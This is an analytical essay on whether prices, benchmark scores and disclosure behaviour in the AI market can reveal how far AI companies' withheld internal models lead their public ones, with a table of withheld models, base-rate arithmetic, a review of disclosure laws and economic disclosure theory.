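# What the Public Market for AI Models Can Reveal About Unreleased Ones

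## What is hidden, what is on sale, and what would count as evidence

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, sell access to some of them, and keep others to themselves. A withheld model works, and staff use or test it, but outside customers cannot buy it. A restricted model is available only to outside users the company selects. The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best model on general sale. Outsiders cannot observe this gap directly, but in the market they can observe prices, test scores, release dates, and how readily customers swap one company's model for another's. The question is whether anyone can infer the size of the gap from those facts.

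Forecasters care about unreleased models because a trend drawn through released models can differ from one that includes the withheld ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at public models could make a case that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this case fails once internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz was discussing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a rare look inside a company. Staff of METR, an outside evaluation group, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even so, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that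 METR found most informative, to remove what "could accelerate other AI developers".

Regulators are not much better placed. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks how a developer has used its model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. Internal use matters because a company that builds its next models with its best current one is shaping what the public will get, and when, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues at length.

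Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that it would be "impossible to confidently extrapolate" the uses and risks of internal systems from the outside. We can now check this claim, at least for market evidence, because large gaps between internal and public systems existed in 2026 and later came to light.

### What customers buy

Most business customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is often one token, and a long, rare one is several. The API price is what the company charges developers per million tokens, usually with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. If the rates were $5 for reading and $25 for writing, a job in which the model read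 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost $1.00 plus $0.50, or $1.50.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to repair. Benchmarks become less useful as scores approach 100%, because models with very different abilities then get nearly the same score, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, then gives each model a single score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary and Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working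 time) that a model completes half the time. Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results, which excludes most withheld models.

Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. Companies distill their own models so they can sell much of the ability at a fraction of the running cost. A rival can also distill another company's model by buying access and saving the answers. So a product on sale may be a smaller copy of a model its maker never sold, and selling the original would give competitors training material.

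### Four kinds of hidden capability

People who say that a company "has something better" may mean quite different things.

Some people use "unreleased model" to mean an unfinished training checkpoint, a copy of the model that developers save as training proceeds. A checkpoint may beat every product at mathematics and still be unreliable to work with, because it has not yet been trained to follow instructions. It counts as a withheld model only once staff can use or test it.

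Others mean a finished model awaiting release, which is routine. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal testing and refinement, and OpenAI reported spending six months on such work before it released GPT-4. In these cases the company does have a model that the public lacks, but it intends to release it.

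A model can also be too expensive to serve widely. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large base model and withhold it, "not only because it's not economical but also because it risks distillation", then distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell. Customers would then already have some of the hidden model's capability.

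Finally, a company may hold a model back because it considers the model dangerous or strategically valuable. A model that finds security holes at scale will also find them for attackers. One that is good at AI research speeds up the work of whoever has it, and AI Frontiers asked why a company would sell that advantage to competitors. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and the answers are predictions rather than reports of what companies have done.

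The distinction matters because each kind of unreleased model would leave a different trace in the market, if any. A checkpoint that nobody could sell should have no effect on prices. A model three weeks from launch might lead its owner to discount the old product or say less about it. A costly model occupies chips and would carry a high price if it ever went on sale. The owner of a strategically valuable model has a motive to suppress any trace of it. Models can also change category. Cheaper chips can make a costly model sellable, and an alarming test result can turn a routine wait into an open-ended one.

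To learn about unreleased models from the market, we must distinguish models that customers can buy from those they can't. Some writers, such as Charnock and colleagues, count a model as "internally deployed" if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, even if customers can buy it too. That definition makes sense for safety oversight.

### Months and points

One can state the gap between internal and public models in months or in points on an index, and the same pair of models can look far apart by one measure and close by the other.

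Calling an unreleased model "six months ahead" is ambiguous unless the speaker says whether the months measure progress or the delay before release. Suppose a company finishes a model 7 points better than its best product on the Epoch index and releases it three weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model is six months ahead in progress but three weeks ahead by the calendar. If another company spends eight months testing a model only 3 points better than the one it sells, its customers wait eight months for less than three months of progress.

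The exchange rate between points and months also moves. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, in the same Epoch AI analysis, and at that rate 7 points is fourteen months. At Anthropic the rate seems to have risen sharply. METR fitted the scores of the company's models, released and internal, and found about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, on Anthropic's own version of the index; the figures are as Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI trends, reports them. A company that always released its models four months after finishing them would, at those rates, have gone from a gap of 5 points to one of nearly 10 without becoming any more secretive. (The change of pace is itself uncertain. METR's ratio of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it drops to 1.4 when other developers' models go into the fit.)

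Outsiders can measure the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but its length in months depends on the method. Epoch AI put the average gap for January to May 2026 at 8 points, or four months. Yet it compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Both figures follow from Epoch's method. To count months, Epoch looks for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open one, and it treats the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled datasets. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher increases the gap from four months to six.

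Gaps measured in index points are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so the gaps can change. An earlier estimate of its own put the open-closed gap at about 7 points and compared it to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but those two models are about 3 points apart on the later version. The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can tune for. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that benchmark data may only be good enough to rank models. If so, equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability, and a gap in points is closer to "clearly better" than to a measured distance. It is therefore sensible to name the index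 and its version, and to give the calendar delay separately.

### How far an observation should move belief

It is easy to show that some fact about the market fits a story about a secret model. The harder question is how well the same fact fits the opposite story. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if a large gap exists, divided by its probability if no large gap exists. Bayes' rule then says:

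odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief, or even odds, that a given company has a large gap. They then notice that the company and its main rival charge almost the same for their best products. Assume, purely for illustration, that the probability of this is 0.8 if the gap is large and 0.9 if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by 0.8/0.9 gives about 0.89, which lowers the belief from 50% to 47%. The belief barely changes because similar prices were very likely in either case.

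An unlikely observation can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely when the gap is large than when it is not. For example, the probability that a company publishes a result in a given month that no model on sale can reproduce might be 0.3 if the gap is large and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so seeing such a result would raise belief in a large gap from 50% to 86%.

Failing to see that striking result is also evidence, but much weaker. Its ratio is 0.7/0.95, which lowers a 50% belief only to 42%. The effect of evidence also depends on the starting belief. Someone already 90% sure of a large gap would still be 89% sure after learning about the matching prices. Four independent observations with a ratio of 0.89 each would lower a 50% belief to 38%. But similar prices and similar scores may both come from competition among the same companies, in which case multiplying their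 ratios counts that competition twice.

A "large" gap also has to be defined first, for instance as more than six months of progress. Finished models routinely wait for release, so nearly every company has some gap, and evidence that one exists does little to show that it is large.

### Four signals, each with two readings

Each of four features of the market can suggest opposite conclusions about withheld models, so these features may be weak evidence. A fact that fits both conclusions equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it favors neither.

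Price convergence occurs when rival models of similar quality come to sell at similar prices. A reassuring inference is that no company has a secret advantage, because a company with much better technology would undercut the others or charge a premium. A suspicious reader could infer from the same prices that companies must be keeping their best work elsewhere, because they gain little by selling it if AI models have become commodities.

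A more ambitious argument starts from price levels. Chips that serve customers cannot also do research, so serving customers has an opportunity cost. If a withheld model could do enormously valuable work on those chips, the argument goes, the company would not rent them out for a few dollars per million tokens, so cheap access means no such model exists. Other people conclude from the same low prices that the public model must have been distilled from a much stronger one. Forecasters also look at prices further up the supply chain. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be trending up, as one would expect if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips.

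Benchmark clustering, the tendency of leading companies' scores to bunch together, has a plausible, reassuring explanation. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, the others identify and replicate the key advances, and the lead disappears. The record fits this reasonably well. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for roughly a year after March 2023, and by July 2026 no later model had led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the cycle begins when a company deploys its new model at scale, which the owner of a withheld model has not done. On the suspicious reading, the scores are too close to be an accident, and companies release just enough to match each other while keeping the rest in reserve.

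Fungibility is the degree to which customers can swap one model for another without loss. When customers switch freely, it is about equally natural to conclude either that no company knows how to do anything the others cannot, or that each company has kept its distinctive work off the market, where rivals would copy it. Both conclusions assume that the interchangeability of today's products is a fair guide to what the companies could have sold.

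## Withheld models that later became known

To test whether any of these signals responds to a hidden model, we need periods when we know a company had one. Companies have disclosed enough withheld models, usually after the fact, to provide a short record. In the table, "general release" means any customer could buy or use the model, so access for selected partners does not count.

| Model | First internal use or result | First disclosure | General release | Reason for the delay |
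|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Unknown; working by 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 (largest version) | Fear of misuse |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023, to paying ChatGPT users | Testing and refinement |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Unknown; test scores by 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Safety testing and further development |
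| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | None under its own name | Experimental; OpenAI expected to sell nothing as good at mathematics for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; selected partners only | Cybersecurity abilities |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None stated; it came with new safeguards |
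| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google DeepMind) | Unknown | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Cyber defenders got it first |
| "Internal frontier model" (OpenAI) | Unknown; a result by September 2026 | September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | Safety, according to unnamed sources |
| Research versions of Claude (Anthropic) | Unknown; a result by 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | Safety, according to unnamed sources |

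Only the row for Mythos Preview gives the day staff began using a model widely. For GPT-4, we know the month training ended. For most of the others, the earliest known date is the day the company showed a result or announced the model. The true start was earlier, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### Why the models waited

OpenAI held back GPT-4 and o3 for routine testing and refinement. It launched GPT-4 about seven months after training ended. Microsoft had opened a new Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023, and on the day GPT-4 launched, it revealed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of the model. Testers had therefore been using an early GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI published o3's test scores in December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, in April. ARC Prize, a foundation that ran one of the December tests, later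 reported that the released o3 was a different version from the one it had tested, so the December scores did not necessarily describe the model customers got.

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought this caution was reasonable at the time, although the model turned out to be harmless. He called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its maker at first kept from the public entirely. This is true only of models that a company announced and then declined to sell, since GPT-4 also existed for months before anyone could buy it.

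Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the clearest dates of any document in the record. A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, after 42 days of internal use, Anthropic announced the model and opened it to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work only. It gave the model's cybersecurity abilities as the main reason for not selling it. Most of the card's test results come from the final version, and Anthropic has not said how much weaker the February version was.

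According to a footnote in the card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. So even someone who had read the rules and guessed how capable the model was could not have predicted the decision.

Customers got a model comparable to Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, 105 days after staff first used the Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with extra filters, which detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most tasks and about as well as Opus 4.8 on the filtered ones. The filters also cover attempts at distillation and some narrow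 kinds of work on building large AI models, such as the design of AI chips. Because Anthropic had put its best model on sale but withheld part of its ability, the gap between its internal and public models could be close to zero on a general index and large in one field.

Google DeepMind's delay was much shorter. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October, and 13 days later *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. In between, only cybersecurity companies had it, according to *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026). Outsiders still knew roughly how good it was. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Carbon 59 points on its index,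 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's own teams had already watched Carbon work for days at a time on long engineering tasks, so internal use must have begun before 28 October, but Google didn't say when.

Outsiders learned of the other unreleased models of 2026 from the mathematics they produced. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. But 102 days later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found working with Claude (Harrison Dupré,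 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof may well have used different techniques, so Anthropic's August remark was not necessarily wrong. Still, the episode hints that even people with full access to a model can have trouble predicting what the next few months will bring.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with many more results from what the company called an "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number of papers at 722. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported three further discoveries, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing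 assumption about how much time certain logic problems must take.

A checked proof is better evidence of a model's ability than an executive's remark, because other people can verify it. But it doesn't measure the gap between the withheld model and the one on sale, because success also depends on how much computing the company used, how much its mathematicians helped, and how well the problem suited the method. To measure the gap, someone would have to give the model on sale the same problem and the same amount of computing.

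### The known windows

We can be confident of three periods in which a company had a stronger model than the one it sold: August 2025 for OpenAI, 24 February to 7 April 2026 for Anthropic, and 16 October to 24 November 2026 for both.

The evidence for withheld models in August 2025 is an experimental OpenAI model and a statement by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In July the model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for months. It launched GPT-5, a different model, on 7 August, and about a week later Altman told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5.

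The dates for the early 2026 window come from Anthropic. The last window starts on the day an internal Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Anthropic's account in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been publishing results from an unreleased model for at least ten days. The window ends on 24 November, the date of a news report that both companies still had unreleased models, so the gap may have lasted longer.

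Outsiders knew far more in some of these windows than in others. OpenAI had announced its olympiad result by August 2025, and both companies were advertising what their unreleased models could do in October 2026. If a price or a share moved in those weeks, the cause may have been these public announcements. The early 2026 window comes closest to a real secret, but some information leaked. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an outside researcher's guesses about the situation at the start of April, named Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud before Anthropic's announcement. The cleanest test of whether market data can reveal a hidden model therefore covers one company for less than six weeks.

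### What people have said about the size of the gap

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune in 2024 that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes her further as calling this a "completely different trajectory" from that of earlier technologies, because it gave people time to get used to AI and prepare for it. Murati knew the models first-hand, but she was also defending OpenAI's policy of gradual release, which a small gap supported.

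The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred from Murati's remark that a significant improvement in OpenAI's public models was unlikely in the near future. Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, took the remark as confirmation that the technology had reached a plateau. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, with large gains in mathematics. Murati may still have been right, since OpenAI has not said how well that model worked when she gave the interview. The mistake was to treat a remark about the gap between public and unreleased models on one day as a forecast, because a company with little unreleased progress in June can have a much better model by September.

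Altman gave a very different impression in August 2025, when he told reporters at a dinner that "we have better models" but that OpenAI could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity", meaning chips (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). This too is a first-hand statement by someone with an interest in it. GPT-5 had just had a bad launch, and at the same dinner Altman said to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers, which would be easier to justify if better models were waiting only for chips. The olympiad result makes the claim believable, but in the quoted remark he did not name the models or say what they were better at, and "better" could mean anything from a slight improvement to a new generation.

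The two statements are compatible. More than a year separates them, and a gap can open in that time. Murati was also comparing against what people could use for free, while Altman was comparing against OpenAI's newest flagship.

The strongest claim about the size of the gap comes from anonymous sources. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The story draws on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", a description that could cover both people who had used the models and people who had only heard colleagues discuss them. These sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely. Alarmed staff have more reason than others to talk to a journalist, so they are probably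 overrepresented among the sources.

There are still good reasons to accept the central claim. Mills could point to the public mathematical proofs, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the models existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But "far more powerful" could describe a lead of three months or of a year, and it could refer to research mathematics alone or to ordinary office work as well.

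The Redwood Research estimates were explicitly guesses, but they are more useful in one respect, because they include numbers that later evidence could contradict. They put the best public models at tasks of a bit over an hour, at an 80% success rate, and the best internal models at a bit under two hours, which is less than one doubling. Another guess was that Anthropic's public models might be more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, Anthropic's customers had better tools than OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI's internal models gave it no lead over the market, however far ahead they were of its public ones.

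### How often a company has something better

Most of these statements would be true of a typical AI company on a typical day. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company releases a new best model every *I* days, and its staff start using each one *L* days before release. For the first *I* − *L* days after a release, the company has nothing better than its product. For the remaining *L* days it does. So, as long as *L* is smaller than *I*:

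share of days on which a stronger model exists = *L* / *I*

If *L* is at least as long as *I*, the share is 100%, because staff are already using the next model when the current one goes on sale.

If *L* is the 42 days during which Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview and its partners did not, and *I* is 75 days, or about five releases a year, the share is 42/75, or 56%. On a random day, such a company is more likely than not to have a stronger model in-house.

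The share depends heavily on *L*, and the only exact value on record is 42 days. If staff typically get a model two weeks before customers do, the share falls to 19%. The 42 days also end with a release to selected partners. Ordinary customers waited 105 days for a comparable model, which is longer than the assumed interval between releases, so by that measure the share is 100%. Irregular releases can lower the share. If half the intervals last 30 days and half last 120, the average is still 75, but a model can lead the public one for at most 30 days of a short interval, so the share becomes (30 + 42)/(30 + 120), or 48%.

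If three companies each have a stronger unreleased model 56% of the time, and their schedules are independent, the chance that at least one of them has one today is 1 − 0.44³, or about 91%.

So a stronger model usually exists, and market evidence such as prices and benchmarks will rarely change that conclusion. The matching prices in the earlier example, with their likelihood ratio of 0.89, would lower the probability only from 56% to 53%. Altman's statement is less interesting too, since the chief executive of a company with routine internal testing could truthfully make it most of the time. Its timing is more informative, because in the simple model a company with an *L* of 42 days has nothing better during the first month after a launch, and Altman was speaking about a week after one. Either OpenAI's staff were using new models well over two months before release, or the company was developing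 several lines of models at once.

The more useful question is how much stronger the hidden model is. The same arithmetic gives a first estimate. If a company's models improve steadily by *r* points a year, each release is *r* × *I*/365 points better than the last. The company holds that advantage on *L*/*I* of all days. Multiplying the two gives the average gap:

average gap = *r* × *L* / 365

With 42 days of internal use, the average gap is 1.6 points at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. It is 3.3 points at METR's rate of about 29 points a year for Anthropic's recent models.

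The release interval, *I*, drops out of the formula for the average gap. A company that releases twice as often makes steps half as large, but it has a stronger model in-house twice as much of the time, so the average gap is the same. A release calendar therefore doesn't reveal the average gap, which depends on *L* and *r*. Outsiders can estimate *r* from the models on sale if internal progress keeps the same pace, but they cannot see *L*.

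In this routine case the gap also never exceeds one release's worth of progress, or 75 days, which is well short of the six months given earlier as an example of a "large" gap. A large gap arises only if a company holds models back for much longer or makes an unusually big jump. Anthropic reported such a jump for Mythos Preview, with gains above the company's earlier trend. Evidence about hidden models is therefore most valuable when it distinguishes a long hold or a big jump from ordinary testing.

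### Models missing from the record

These estimates all come from disclosed models. The table omits any model that a company used for a year and retired without disclosing, and any that staff are using now but nobody has mentioned. This biases the record toward short waits. Suppose a company kept eight models in-house for 40 days each and two others for two years without telling anyone. The average wait in the public record would be 40 days, but the true average would be 178.

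In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire working lives. By November 2026, according to Mills, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the companies should use future frontier models only internally. If the companies do, average waits calculated from past releases will be too short.

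Companies also choose which withheld models to talk about, and they get better publicity from a model that proves a famous conjecture than from one that is slightly better at spreadsheets. The disclosed models are therefore probably more impressive than the typical withheld one, which makes gaps look larger than they usually are. We don't know whether this effect outweighs that of the missing long waits, so the 56% base rate is a starting point that could be much too high or much too low.

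### What companies must disclose about internal models

Disclosure laws could reveal some withheld models, but the current ones mostly require disclosure when a model is released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one.

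Both laws do have separate rules for internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes as of January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". The quarterly summaries mentioned earlier, which New York also requires, are confidential. They need not include the underlying test data, and neither law gives regulators a way to check them independently.

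Quarterly reports are also infrequent compared with these windows. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so if a 42-day period of internal use began at a random time, a reporting date would fall within it only 46% of the time. Otherwise, regulators relying on the summaries would first read about the model after its maker had announced it.

Regulators learn about accidents faster. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and within 24 hours in both states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules don't require a company to report a withheld model that causes no incident. California also protects certain employees who report concerns. New York requires large developers to register and to renew the registration every two years, so the state knows who is building frontier models but not which models they have.

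European law is broader as written. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, though it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that a company using a model to speed up its commercial AI development should not qualify for that exemption. The accompanying code of practice asks developers to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but the detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

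A US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model used only in-house.

As of January 2026, none of these laws required a company to tell the public that it had a stronger model than the one it was selling. Voluntary reports can also omit such models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if the company itself judges that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

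## Theory: when a company reveals its best technology and when it stays silent

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the public about withheld models, so outsiders mostly learned what the companies chose to disclose. Economists have studied this kind of choice since about 1980, usually for sellers of ordinary goods or managers who want a high share price. Their theories help us judge whether an AI company's silence is evidence for or against its having a strong withheld model.

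Disclosing a model is different from releasing it, as o3 and Claude Mythos Preview showed. Most of the theory is about disclosure. Release timing depends more on how many customers the company stands to win or lose.

### Silence as a sign of weakness

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and buyers can count them after the sale, so the seller cannot lie about the number but may say nothing. A sensible buyer assumes that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised at least three and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer takes a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

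Economists call this unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students above that level have reason to reveal their grades. The process stops only when all but the very worst have disclosed.

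Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never return, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. If AI companies behaved as in Grossman's model, a company withholding an excellent model would prove that it had one, and outsiders could assume that a silent company had nothing much.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Customers assume the worst about anything he conceals, so he conceals nothing. Milgrom also pointed out that this requires a strong assumption, that customers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No outsider can verify that for an AI company. In another version of the model, customers can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. An AI company does much the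 same when it runs fifty benchmarks and shows eight results in its launch announcement. Milgrom's skeptical customer would assume that the missing scores are no better than the worst one shown.

### Costs and doubt

Companies do keep secrets, so later economists looked for what stops the unraveling. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) considers the most convincing cost to be giving away proprietary information. If an AI company publishes a test result, rivals may learn which approach is worth copying.

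Suppose a company's best model has a quality *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. If the company proves its quality, outsiders value it at *x*, but it pays a cost *c* and keeps *x* − *c*. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average quality of silent companies. Better companies gain more from proof, so there is some threshold *T* above which they all disclose. The silent ones then range evenly from 0 to *T* and average *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

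*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

If disclosing costs 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent, and a company at 0.2 gets 0.1 either way. If it costs 0.5 or more, no company gains from disclosing, because even a perfect company would keep at most 0.5, the average of all companies, which it could get by staying silent.

Some evidence suggests that costs of this kind matter. Smith lists studies of firms that redact contracts they must file with US regulators, and of managers who decline to answer analysts' questions about amounts, places and dates during calls. In these cases everyone knows that the managers have the information, so a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for withholding it.

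The other explanation for silence is that outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. If some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive and a seller who knows that the product is bad says nothing. The same could be true of an AI company, since a model partway through training may have no results worth reporting.

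Let *p* be the probability that a company has no result. Outsiders expect average quality, 0.5, from such a company. At the threshold, *T* must equal the average for everyone who is silent, a mix of companies with no result and companies with a result below *T*:

*T* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*], so *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*)

If a quarter of companies have no result, the threshold is one third. Half of the silent companies then have nothing to report, and the other half are hiding a poor result.

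This threshold is always below 0.5, so only companies with below-average results hide them. In both Dye's model and Verrecchia's fixed-cost model (unless the cost is prohibitive), the best companies prove how good they are, as they do in Grossman's. In either model, continued silence should lower our estimate of what a company has.

### When the strongest companies have the most to lose

That conclusion holds only if disclosure costs an outstanding company no more than a mediocre one, which seems doubtful for AI. Rivals have more reason to copy a stronger result, thieves to steal it and regulators to intervene. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies firms whose cost of disclosure rises with their information advantage over outsiders.

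For example, suppose the cost of disclosure is 0.8*x*² instead of fixed, where the 0.8 is only illustrative. A company of quality 0.5 then pays 0.2 to disclose and keeps 0.3, while a company of quality 1 pays 0.8 and keeps 0.2. A company of quality 0.625 keeps the most, 0.3125.

In one equilibrium, no company discloses. Outsiders value every company at the overall average of 0.5, and no company can get more than 0.3125 by disclosing. They therefore all stay silent, which makes the outsiders' valuation correct.

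There is also an equilibrium in which the middle discloses and both ends stay silent. Call the value of a silent company *s*. A company discloses if *x* − 0.8*x*² is greater than *s*. That expression rises and then falls as quality increases, so it equals *s* at two points, a lower one *L* and an upper one *U*. It is symmetric around 0.625, so *U* = 1.25 − *L*. And *s* must match the average quality of the companies below *L* and above *U*:

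*L* − 0.8*L*² = (*L*² + 1 − *U*²) / [2(*L* + 1 − *U*)]

Substituting for *U* gives *L* ≈ 0.278, *U* ≈ 0.972 and *s* ≈ 0.216. The bottom 28% of companies stay silent because they have little to show, and the top 3% do so because disclosure would leave them with less than 0.216.

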